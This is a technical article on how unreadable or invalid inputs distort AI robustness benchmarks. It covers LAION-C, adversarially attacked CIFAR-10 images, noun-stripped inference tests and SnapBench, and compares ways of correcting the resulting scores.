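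Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, met this requirement on 100 problems from GSM8K. It scored 6% when given only the question and 97% when given the worked solution. Altering the middle third of the solution left accuracy at 97%, as if the model had noticed and corrected the errors. Altering the final third reduced accuracy to 21%.

The solutions ended with a line stating the answer, and the model was mostly copying it. In a separate experiment with 300 problems per condition, its accuracy was 95% when the steps were wrong but the last line was right, and 40% when the steps were right but the last line was wrong. When Garcia replaced the answer line with neutral text, altering the final third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. A tester therefore has to run the question-only test and also check for copies of the answer elsewhere in the material. Such copies would also explain the high scores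 with Yang and colleagues' filler documents.

A model that scores well when given only the questions may not need the documents, so a small loss of accuracy when they are degraded is weak evidence of robustness. When the documents are false, the same high score shows that the model could find the right answer without them. A large loss of accuracy is then a real failure, provided that the instructions allowed the model to use what it knew.

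## What does it show when a model answers inputs that people cannot read?

Suppose a tester covers a photograph of a boat until nobody can tell what it shows, and a model still answers "boat". The answer matches the original label, so it raises the model's robust accuracy. Whether the answer is evidence of robustness depends on how the model reached it. The table gives four possible explanations and a check for each.

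| Explanation | How the model might arrive at "boat" | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| It uses evidence that people miss | A few uncovered pixels show the edge of a hull | Erase the boat but leave the background. Accuracy should fall. |
| It uses the background or a habit of the dataset | There is water in the corners | Erase the boat but leave the background. Accuracy should hold up. |
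| It memorised the item | The photograph and its label were in the training data | Use photographs taken after training. Accuracy should fall. |
| It guesses a favoured label | It calls most unreadable pictures "boat" | Count how often it answers "boat" for other classes. |

A model that gives the same answer to every unreadable input scores no better than random guessing when all labels are equally common, but it can score much higher when some labels are more common than others. On a yes-or-no test where 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that answers "yes" to every unreadable input scores 70%.

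### People and models on six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues compared people and models on LAION-C, whose strongest distortions leave many pictures unrecognisable. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as bird, boat and chair, and used 273 photographs from each category. They applied six distortions to each photograph at five levels, which produced 131,040 test images. The models tested were 58 image classifiers, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which labelled a sample of 48,000 images.

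Nineteen students labelled 600 images each. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the best-observer scores below come from at least three people. EVA-G is the classifier with the highest overall score.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Average observer | Best observer | EVA-G |
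|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the scene in short line segments | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Makes alternate squares lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the scene with circles, squares and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
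| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. That is true of the overall average, but EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, where it averages 77.2% and the best observers average 46.5%. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, it averages 57.7% and the best observers 64.0%. Each observer's score for a distortion is based on about 300 images, so it could be off by five or six points either way. An error that size could explain the small difference on Vertical Lines, but not leads of 34 and 41 points.

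Luminance Checkerboard is the best candidate for a corruption where models use real evidence that people miss. It changes the brightness of an image without covering anything, so information about the object is still there for a model to use. Li and colleagues suggest that the leading models may process light and dark regions separately, which would help them ignore the pattern.

The results for covered pictures are harder to interpret. The shapes hide about 62% of the object at the mildest level and 93% at the strongest, and the stickers hide a similar share. Li and colleagues think that some models succeed by using whatever background is still visible. They also suggest that training on partly hidden images may help, since the EVA models learned this way. But BEiT-v2, another classifier trained on partly hidden images, scored 43.8% on Stickers and only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, so such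 training can't be the whole explanation.

Background alone can help a model identify an object. Suppose a test has 100 pictures of boats and 1,500 pictures from the other 15 categories, and open water appears in 80 of the boat pictures and 75 (5%) of the others. A model that answers "boat" whenever it detects water will give that answer 155 times and be right 80 times, or 52%, without any information about the boat itself. Li and colleagues did not test which cues the models used, so the share of EVA-G's success that came from backgrounds is unknown.

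### Is the information still there?

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions destroyed the information needed to answer. To check whether the images were still solvable, Li and colleagues further trained ViT-H, a large classifier, on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After, strongest level only |
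|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 47.7% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 14.3% |

The large gains show that the distorted images still contained a lot of usable signal, but not that every image did. The 67.4% for Stickers combines 98.8% at the mildest level with 14.3% at the strongest, and the latter falls to about 9% when corrected for guessing. Some signal survives in the most distorted images, but the check gives no reason to think that most of them are solvable.

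Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. In the breakdown by level, the scores before training average 45.4% for Stickers and 12.3% for Geometric Shapes, but the overall scores are given as 24.6% and 64.4%. The scores after training agree better, although Stickers averages 61.0% instead of 67.4%. The conclusion that training helped a great deal holds for all the distortions except Stickers, where the gain might be 16 or 43 points, depending on which figures are used.

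A trained model's failure would be weak evidence that the information had gone, because the information can survive in a form the model can't use, as in an encrypted sentence. For example, if a tester shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, a network designed to look for edges between neighbouring pixels might still do badly after training. Li and colleagues call the scores after training an upper bound for ordinary models, but they also say better training might raise those scores.

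A solvability check also can't show where the signal is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their trained classifier probably relied on features that people wouldn't use. An earlier paper, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), found that classifiers made confident predictions on CIFAR-10 with 95% of each image masked, when people could make out nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, pixels from the border of the image were enough. Those pixels were unaltered, so the procedure had not added a signal to them, as may have happened with Borji's noise pictures. They reflected real patterns in the benchmark, which may not hold for photographs taken elsewhere.

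### Why did people lead in another study?

Shen and colleagues found that no model matched human accuracy over the full range of damage. This seems to contradict the LAION-C results, but the studies used different viewing times, observers, corruptions and models.

Viewing time can't explain why the two studies disagree. Shen and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds, and Li and colleagues for 2.5 seconds. Longer viewing should help people, but people did worse relative to the models in Li and colleagues' study.

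The choice of observers should also have had the opposite effect. Shen and colleagues averaged the performance of thousands of online participants, while Li and colleagues tested students in a darkened laboratory, paid bonuses for good scores and reported the best results.

The corruptions are a much better explanation. Within LAION-C alone, EVA-G ranges from 9 points behind the best observer on Mosaic to 41 points ahead on Geometric Shapes. Shen and colleagues used noise, blur, frost and changes of colour and brightness, and the human lead was largest on blur. Like blur, Mosaic removes fine detail and leaves the broad layout, and people did comparatively well on it. In LAION-C, the models gained most on corruptions that paste objects over the picture, which none of the 14 corruptions in Shen's study did.

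The comparison also depends on which models are tested. At least eight of the 21 models that Shen and colleagues tested were versions of ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 scored only 19.9% on LAION-C and did worse than the average human observer on all six distortions, so people would have outperformed the models on LAION-C too if only models like these had been tested.

The proportion of severely damaged images may also contribute. The best models in Shen's study overtook people on Gaussian noise only when the noise was near its most severe, and LAION-C gives more weight to such images because its levels continue until performance falls to chance. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test the same models and people on both sets of images.

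The newest models in the published LAION-C results date from 2024, and comparisons with later models have used different tasks. On *DistortBench*, the task was to name the distortion in an image. A majority vote of people was right on 65.7% of images, and the best of 18 models on 61.9%. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting connected shapes, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. The models' trouble with scanning a picture for such puzzles is weak evidence about whether they can recognise a boat under stickers.

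### Removing the nouns from a sentence

With text, a tester can remove a whole class of words and know exactly which ones are left. This makes it easier to find out what a model uses to answer.

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The nurse gave the patient an extra blanket" contradicts "The patient did not get a blanket". Without nouns, the sentences become "The gave the an extra" and "The did not get a". A reader can't tell who got what, but the word "not" remains. It hints at a contradiction, because people who write contradictions for these tests often add "not".

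Talman and co-workers published experiments of this kind in 2021 and 2022. RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained for each task, scored 87.9% on MNLI and 72.8% when they removed every noun from the test. Human readers found many of the altered items difficult or impossible. When the researchers also removed the nouns from the training text, RoBERTa scored 77.5%, so the experiment also served as a check on whether the altered items could be solved.

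Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the work with eight large language models. They compared MNLI with ANLI, a similar test whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer giveaway words. To compare systems with different starting scores, they calculated R, the share of above-chance performance each system kept. In their own run, RoBERTa fell from 87.8% to 72.8% on MNLI. Chance is 33.3%, so R = (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

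Damaged text also pushed the models towards one answer. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items, compared with 52% on intact text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all the items before picking the highest. For example, if the averages are 0.70 for neutral, 0.20 for entailment and 0.10 for contradiction, an item with scores of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25 has neutral as its raw answer. After the subtraction, its scores are −0.10, −0.05 and 0.15, so the corrected answer is contradiction.

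The correction raised the share that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept on MNLI from 22% to 49%. It needs a score for each option but doesn't use the correct answers. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 didn't return these scores, so their figures in the next table are uncorrected and may be too low. The table shows R after nouns were removed, and its last two columns come from new items.

| System | MNLI | ANLI | New items in MNLI's style | New items without cues |
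|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72% on MNLI and 14 to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models differ in size but were trained on the same data, and they kept almost the same share on MNLI, so size made little difference.

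Grok 4.7, the only tested model that reasons before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI, but Mistral Large 3 kept only about 1.6 times as much, so Grok stands out less than they suggest. They also tested Grok on only 400 items per task, so its MNLI figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Results from one model on a small sample can't show that reasoning removes the difference between the two tasks.

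### Memory or shortcuts?

A model might do well on damaged MNLI items because it recognises them from its training data. In that case, damage should reduce its accuracy less on items that appeared in the data than on other items.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked whether test items appeared in the training data of the OLMo models, which is public. They searched an earlier version of that data for exact 13-word sequences and found matches for 21% of MNLI's premises and over 70% of those in ANLI's first two rounds. The models' performance fell most on ANLI, the test with more matches. For all four open models, they also compared results on items with and without a matching premise. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. The search would have missed paraphrased copies, and too few complete items turned up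 to compare.

The new items are better evidence because no model can have memorised them. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models not under test wrote hypotheses for them, either in MNLI's style or with instructions to avoid known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept 368 items on which the labels agreed: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid known cues, and 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of an article.

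All eight models kept at least as much on the new MNLI-style items as on MNLI itself, so such results don't require memorisation. All eight also kept more on the MNLI-style items than on those without cues. If the cues are words like "not", removing those words should reverse this advantage, and it did reverse when only nouns and verbs remained. The seven models tested this way kept 42 to 59% on the MNLI-style items and 62 to 74% on those without cues.

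There is strong evidence that models use shortcuts, but shortcuts explain only part of the difference between MNLI and ANLI. OLMo 3 32B kept 75% on the new MNLI-style items, 57% on the new items without the known cues, and 19% on ANLI. Removing those cues accounts for 18 of the 56 points. ANLI is also harder, and its writers selected items that models got wrong. Either could account for some of the rest. The new items without the known cues may still contain weaker ones, because a simple classifier that read only their hypotheses was right 41.9% of the time.

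There are other reasons for caution. Most of the new items had only one human label. All eight models read the same items, so their results aren't eight independent confirmations. The volunteers labelled only intact sentences, so the study doesn't show how many of the noun-free versions people could still answer.

Background knowledge can have the same effect as a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages. When they removed the passages, five models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance ability to separate "yes" from "no" questions. A classifier that read only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably did not rely on the wording and seem to have used biomedical knowledge they already had.

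### Unreadable inputs as a control

Testers can remove the visual evidence and measure how accurate the model still is, as Garcia's question-only test does with worked solutions. Any remaining accuracy must come from cues, knowledge, memory or guessing.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images and videos from six tests in which models answer questions about them. Four leading models still kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy. Part of that is guessing, because the percentage doesn't subtract the accuracy expected by chance.

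Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the held-out test, it beat every image-reading model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Unlike the radiologists, it had learned the question writers' habits from thousands of examples. A score above human level on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model can interpret an X-ray.

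In some controls of this kind, the model rarely succeeds without the image. GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85 puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* with the pictures and two without them. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of having the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten subject areas. Where the benefit is smallest, even severe corruption of the image will hardly lower accuracy.

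The control score can replace chance as the baseline:

share of evidence still used = (corrupted score − control score) / (clean score − control score)

Suppose a model answering four-option questions scores 90% with clean images, 60% with corrupted images and 50% with no image. With chance (25%) as the baseline, the model keeps (60 − 25) / (90 − 25), or 54%, of its clean-image advantage. With the no-image control as the baseline, it keeps (60 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 25%, which better describes how well it copes with the damage to the image. This second calculation becomes unstable when the clean and control scores are close, because a small error in either then changes the result greatly.

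The way a tester removes the evidence affects the control score. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. A control should therefore use the same instructions as the real test, or it may underestimate what the model can do from the question alone.

A blank picture is also easy to notice, and a model that declines to answer when shown one may still rely on shortcuts when given a real picture. Ahmed and colleagues therefore added wrong pictures, some from the same subject area and some from another. A wrong chest X-ray is a more demanding control than a black rectangle because it resembles the picture the question refers to. It is also harder to score. Two people judged whether a model had answered without evidence, and they disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a wrong picture from the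 same subject area and on 13 of 140 with a blank one.

### When people are the wrong standard

Researchers disagree about whether images that people can't recognise belong in a robustness test. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, leave them out. They reanalysed older experiments with 65 combinations of distortion and strength, and measured severity by its effect on people:

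Δ = (mean on distorted images − mean on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

The means and standard deviation are calculated after converting each observer's accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 100%. If people average 95% on undistorted images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the converted scale, a distortion that lowers their average to 50% has Δ = (0 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −5.9. Blur and noise with the same Δ are then equally difficult for people.

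In the hardest group of conditions, people's accuracy was at chance and their mistakes no longer followed a pattern. Under milder distortions, several people often gave the same wrong label, as they would for a deceptive image. Xu and colleagues were studying whether models make the same mistakes as people. Excluding the hardest conditions was right for that purpose, because those conditions produced no pattern of human mistakes to compare with the models' mistakes.

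Human recognisability is also the right standard for Hu and colleagues' requirement that software should cope whenever a person would, but not for claims about the information in the input. If a network detects a biopsy-confirmed tumour in a mammogram too blurred for radiologists, their failure is no reason to discard the image, because the correct answer depends on the tissue. Likewise, removing every Luminance Checkerboard picture that people got wrong would remove many that EVA-G labelled correctly from an object in plain view.

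A tester who doesn't require inputs to be readable by people needs other evidence that the label can still be recovered and that the signal comes from the object. LAION-C's solvability check provides evidence that the label can be recovered for most of its distortions. Li and colleagues could check whether the signal comes from the object by erasing the objects and repeating the test on the backgrounds alone. The strongest level of the Stickers distortion has little support with or without the requirement that people can read the inputs. Li and colleagues say that the stickers leave little or no meaningful information about the object, and even the classifier trained on them was right only 14.3% of the time.

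## How much do invalid inputs change a robustness score, and what can be done about them?

Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from a standard robustness test and recalculated their best model's score. The score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, although the model's answers did not change.

The test is CIFAR-10 under worst-case search with the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Its ten classes, such as bird, dog and truck, are easy to tell apart, and the best classifiers label almost every clean picture correctly. But under attack, the best score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was about 71% before this 2024 study. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and fitted curves to the results to find out whether larger models and more training data would close the gap. The curves predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computing power was used.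 One possible reason was that some attacked images no longer showed the labelled object, so the researchers had people label the attacked images.

### Screening a model's failures

They attacked the 10,000 test images with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and kept the 2,629 that their best model got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. Of the invalid images, 284 (about 39%) were deceptive, meaning that the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and the rest were ambiguous.

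Dropping the invalid images gives the corrected score:

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

The score depends on how many images the panel rejects. It would be 76.8% with 400 rejections and 81.9% with 1,000.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated human accuracy. On average, the three team members gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 images. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy would be 90.46% on the full test and 96.46% on the valid images alone.

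The correction raised the model's and people's scores by about the same amount, leaving the model 17.0 points behind people, compared with 16.8 before. Invalid images therefore made a perfect score impossible, but they account for almost none of the gap between this model and people.

The human estimate of 90.46% is close to where the fitted curves flatten, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as a sign that the two results support each other. The match may be partly luck, because the curves predict how future models would do against attacks aimed at them, while the people saw images designed to fool one existing model. Attacks on a better model would produce different images, and a larger or smaller share of them could be invalid.

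### How reliable were the judges and the rule?

The three judges knew CIFAR-10 well and worked at home without a time limit, which should have helped them. They also labelled the clean version after each attacked image and saw a running score, so they could learn from their mistakes. But they knew that every image had fooled the model, which may have made them distrust what they saw. Outside judges who saw a mixture of clean images, failed attacks and successful attacks would give better evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three judges is a small sample, and they put some of the images online as a public quiz.

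GPT-4 gave the original label to only 44.12% of the images. In a trial on some of them, it did about 5% better when the prompt included a warning that the images might have been attacked. Some images counted as invalid might therefore have counted as valid with a newer model or a different prompt.

The validity rule is strict about images that show nothing, but lenient about images that could show either of two things. Suppose each of the four judges independently gives the original label with probability p. Leaving confidence aside, an image passes with probability

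1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

| Attacked image | p | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Shows nothing, so judges guess among ten classes | 10% | 5% |
| Could equally be a cat or a dog | 50% | 69% |
| Readable with some effort | 70% | 92% |

The rule would accept most of the cat-or-dog images but also reject 8% of the readable ones. Letting an image pass on one confident answer raises all three rates.

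Some of the images were hard even before the attack. The model's accuracy on clean images was 93.68%, so about 632 of its 2,629 failures would have happened without the attack. People's accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, which Bartoldson and colleagues report was 25% lower than on the clean versions. People must therefore have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions too. A fairer count of the images that the attack made invalid would include only those whose clean versions people had labelled correctly. The team collected the answers needed for this count.

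### Invalid inputs among the successes

Nobody screened the 7,371 attacked images that the model got right. Screening only the failures can never lower a score, because the judges can only reject images the model got wrong. But a model can also get credit for an invalid image if it keeps the original label after the attack has changed what the picture shows.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, deliberately created such images from MNIST digits. Their first method takes a digit, say an 8, and searches the training set for a different digit, perhaps a 3, that closely overlaps it after a small rotation, shift or stretch. It then groups the pixels where the two differ and tries copying different groups onto the 8. A generative model helps to choose the result that looks most like a 3. This method changed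 an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. The second method blends the whole image towards another digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Neither method uses the model under test. Jacobsen and colleagues applied both to the same 100 digits and showed 40 people a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. About ten people judged each altered digit, and a label counted as agreed if at least 70% of them chose it.

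| Change to the digit | New label agreed | Old label agreed | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| Every pixel, by at most 0.3 | 14 | 74 | 12 |

To test classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues used a looser standard, accepting whichever label got the most votes. This gave 55 relabelled digits for the first method and 21 for the second. Among the 55, an ordinary network gave the new label to 54% and kept the old one for the rest. A network designed to resist changes to a few pixels gave the new label to only 38%, which suggests that its resistance made it ignore changes that mattered. But that difference is only about nine digits, and another robust network did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 58%. The second method gave a clearer result. Five of the six networks kept the old label on all 21 digits, and the sixth kept it on 20.

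Dropping these digits would hide a model's errors on them. Suppose a model keeps the old label on all 100 digits altered by the second method. It scores 100% on an ordinary robustness test. If the tester drops the 21 relabelled digits, it still scores 100%, with 79 right out of 79. Its 21 errors show up only if the tester scores it against the labels that people now give, which lowers the score to 79%.

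Training can encourage this fault. Models like Bartoldson's are trained on attacked images that keep their original labels, and the attack made one training image labelled "horse" look partly like a dog. A model trained on many such images may learn to label dogs as horses.

A tester can correct for one-sided screening by having people label a random sample of the successes as well. If a share s of the 7,371 successes are valid, the model's accuracy on valid images is

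7,371s / (7,371s + 1,902)

With s = 95%, this gives 78.6% instead of 79.49%, and with s = 80% it gives 75.6%. The sample doesn't need to be large. If people checked 300 successes and found 285 valid, the Wilson interval for s would be about 92% to 97%, and the score would be between 78.1% and 79.0%. The estimate of human accuracy is more sensitive. If people gave the original label to only 95% of the 7,371 images, their accuracy on the full test would fall from 90.46% to 86.8%.

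### When a severity level is valid for some operations only

Strong random corruptions can produce a much larger share of invalid inputs than this. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested software that identifies things in phone photographs. For example, a user photographs a fish and asks "What kind of fish is this?" The software then ranks 9,085 captioned pictures, and its score is the share of 1,145 such queries for which it ranks a correct picture first.

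The benchmark applies 15 image operations at three severity levels. Averaged over 16 models, the score without corruption was 63.2%, and it fell by 0.8 points at level 1, 3.8 at level 2 and 11.2 at level 3. To find out how much of the level 3 drop was due to the models, annotators checked whether the target was still identifiable in 750 level 3 images, about 50 for each operation. Chen and colleagues give rates for eight of the operations, in two groups.

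| Operations at level 3 | Images with an identifiable target |
|---|---|
| Mosaic, watermark, low light, downscaling, cropping | 10% |
| Compression, motion blur, rotation | 95% |

At severity level 3, rotation turns the photograph upside down but leaves everything in it. Cropping at the same level keeps only 40% of the picture, and downscaling shrinks it to 4% of its original scale. Rotation therefore tests something quite different from cropping and downscaling, even at the same severity level.

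Chen and colleagues also give a figure of 89% for the first group, which is a share of the lost accuracy, not of the images. It seems to be the share of the five operations' own drop that comes from images with unidentifiable targets, since 90% of their images had such targets. The second group's figures fit this reading too, with 5% of the images and 6% of the drop. The 89% could also mean that the five operations cause that share of the whole drop at level 3, but this is hard to reconcile with the main results. If all 15 operations count equally, low light alone would then have to lower the average score by about 72 points, which is more than the 63.2% that the models started with.

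The paper argues that its main findings still hold because they are based on levels 1 and 2 or on averages over all three levels. But level 3 contributes 11.2 of the 15.8 points that go into such an average, or 71%. Chen and colleagues say targets remain identifiable at the lower levels, but all 750 images they checked were from level 3.

They also suggest that the shape of the decline can distinguish the two kinds of failure. They take a steady drop to mean that the model is fragile, and a sudden drop at the last level to mean that the evidence is gone from the images. A sudden drop is a good reason to check the images, but it doesn't prove that the evidence is gone. A fragile model could also fail suddenly at some level of darkness, and the shape depends on how far apart the tester sets the levels.

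The models' scores are another reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' claim that the missing targets set a limit "that no model, however robust, could overcome". After cropping or downscaling at level 3, the average model ranked a correct picture first for 46.9% of queries. The best model did so for 71.0%, compared with 79.1% on clean photographs. If only 10% of the altered photographs had an identifiable target, those could add at most 10 points to a score, so the best model earned at least 61 points on photographs whose targets people couldn't identify. The question alone can't explain this, because the model scored only 24.4% without the photograph.

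The software may have used colours, textures or the background to find a similar picture in the collection. That is easier than what people had to do, which was to name what is in a cropped photograph without seeing the candidate pictures. These photographs are therefore invalid for a claim that software should recognise what people can, but many still work as a test of matching pictures.

### Capping severity and reporting each operation

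Removing the highest level of every operation, as *SWORDBENCH* does with ImageNet-C, would discard Chen and colleagues' upside-down photographs along with the tiny ones. The average drop would shrink from 5.3 points to 2.3, making the models look more than twice as stable. Some of that improvement would be a valid correction, because some of the removed images lack the needed evidence, but some would come from making the test easier.

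A separate cap for each operation works better. The tester could keep rotation, compression and motion blur at level 3 and stop cropping at level 2, if people had checked level 2. Fifty images per operation are too few to estimate the share of identifiable targets precisely when it is near 90%, but they are enough to reject an operation that leaves only 5 targets identifiable, for which the Wilson interval runs from 4% to 21%.

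The tester could also keep every level and print each operation's score beside the share of its images that people could identify. This discards no data and lets readers apply their own cut-off. But it doesn't fix the individual scores, since the score for an operation with 60% identifiable images still mixes valid and invalid inputs. Many readers will also want a single number and will average the scores regardless of how many images are valid.

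### How two filters can reverse a ranking

Dropping individual images is more precise than dropping whole levels of corruption, but the remaining images are no longer a random sample. In a hypothetical test of 100 corrupted photographs, one tester keeps the images that people recognise, and another keeps those that a trained validator recognises.

| Kind of image | Images | Model A correct | Model B correct | People recognise it | Validator recognises it |
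|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly damaged | 60 | 54 | 54 | Yes | Yes |
| Blurred | 20 | 16 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Partly covered | 20 | 6 | 16 | No | Yes |

Both testers drop 20 images, yet they reach opposite conclusions:

| Images scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 76% | 78% |
| Those that people recognise | 70 / 80 = 87.5% | 62 / 80 = 77.5% |
| Those that the validator recognises | 60 / 80 = 75% | 70 / 80 = 87.5% |

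The validator is wrong to reject the blurred images, because people can read them. A tester who wants to know which model best handles the images people can read should use the human filter and prefer A. A tester who wants to make a claim about all recoverable information would first have to check whether the validator recognised the covered images from the objects or only from the backgrounds. In either case, publishing only one of the filtered scores would hide how much the ranking depends on the filter.

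Screening only one model's failures for invalid images also favours that model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images are invalid, and models A and B each match the original label on 700 images, including 20 invalid ones. The 20 invalid images are different for each model. If a tester screens only A's failures, they remove the 80 invalid images that A got wrong, and A scores 700 / 920, or 76.1%. Those 80 include all 20 invalid images that B matched, so B scores 680 / 920, or 73.9%. Screening all 1,000 images would give both models 680 / 900, or 75.6%.

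A worst-case search produces different images for each model, so the 727 rejected images can't serve as a fixed list for testing other models, and each model needs its own screening. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily, so raw scores may also understate the robustness of the strongest models the most.

Filters tend to remove difficult images as well as invalid ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* measured how often four image classifiers mislabelled corrupted CIFAR-10 images. An optional filter kept only images that all four had labelled correctly before corruption. It lowered the error rate from 10.1% to 2.8% for mild frost and from 19.4% to 12.5% for moderate snow.

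The filter leaves out errors that have nothing to do with the corruption, as intended. But if one classifier already gets a picture wrong, a little frost would probably make the others get it wrong too. The 2.8% therefore describes the effect of frost on easy pictures, and the effect on the full dataset could be larger. Morris and colleagues' strict limits on edited text had a similar side effect, ruling out many edits that would have kept the label.

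### Dividing by human accuracy or changing the labels

A tester can also leave all the images in and divide the model's score by the human score. For Bartoldson's model, this gives 73.71 / 90.46, or 81.5%. The table shows the results of applying this and two other corrections to the same answers.

| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.7% |
| Drop all invalid images | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.5% |
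| Drop ambiguous images, relabel deceptive ones | 7,655 / 9,557 | 80.1% |
| Divide by human accuracy | 73.71 / 90.46 | 81.5% |

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's accuracy avoids the need to decide which images are invalid, but it compares only averages. If people are right on 50 of 100 images and a model is right on the other 50, the ratio is 100%, even though the model failed on every image that people could read. The human-relative index helps by comparing people and models at each degree of damage, but it also uses average accuracy, so it can miss such failures. The ratio also depends on the observers. If tired or hurried observers score 80% instead of 90.46%, the same model's ratio rises from 81.5% to 92.1%.

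Relabelling uses information that dropping throws away. If an attack has turned a horse into a clear dog, "dog" becomes the correct answer. But the 80.1% in the table overstates the model's robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image deceptive only if the model agreed with most of the people, so all 284 relabelled images count as successes. Any image that most people put in a wrong class and the model put in a different one was left out, though relabelling it would have added a failure. A fair version would relabel every image on which people agree, whatever the model answered, including those it originally got right.

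### Graded labels

A graded label records how certain or divided people are, so the tester doesn't have to classify each image as valid or invalid. Suppose 60 out of 100 people call a blurred image a dog, 30 call it a cat and 10 call it a horse. The tester could give a model 0.6 points for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "horse". A model can score at most 0.6 on this image, so the tester should divide its total score by the highest total possible across all the images.

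If the model gives a probability for each class, the tester can compare these probabilities with the shares of people who chose each class, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the people's shares are dog 0.6, cat 0.3 and horse 0.1, a model that gives dog 0.9, cat 0.1 and horse 0 chooses the most popular answer but is too confident, and its distance from the people is ½ × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3.

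Graded labels work well for ambiguous images, but they require many human answers for each image. Using them also means taking what people see as the truth, which would be wrong for mammograms with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

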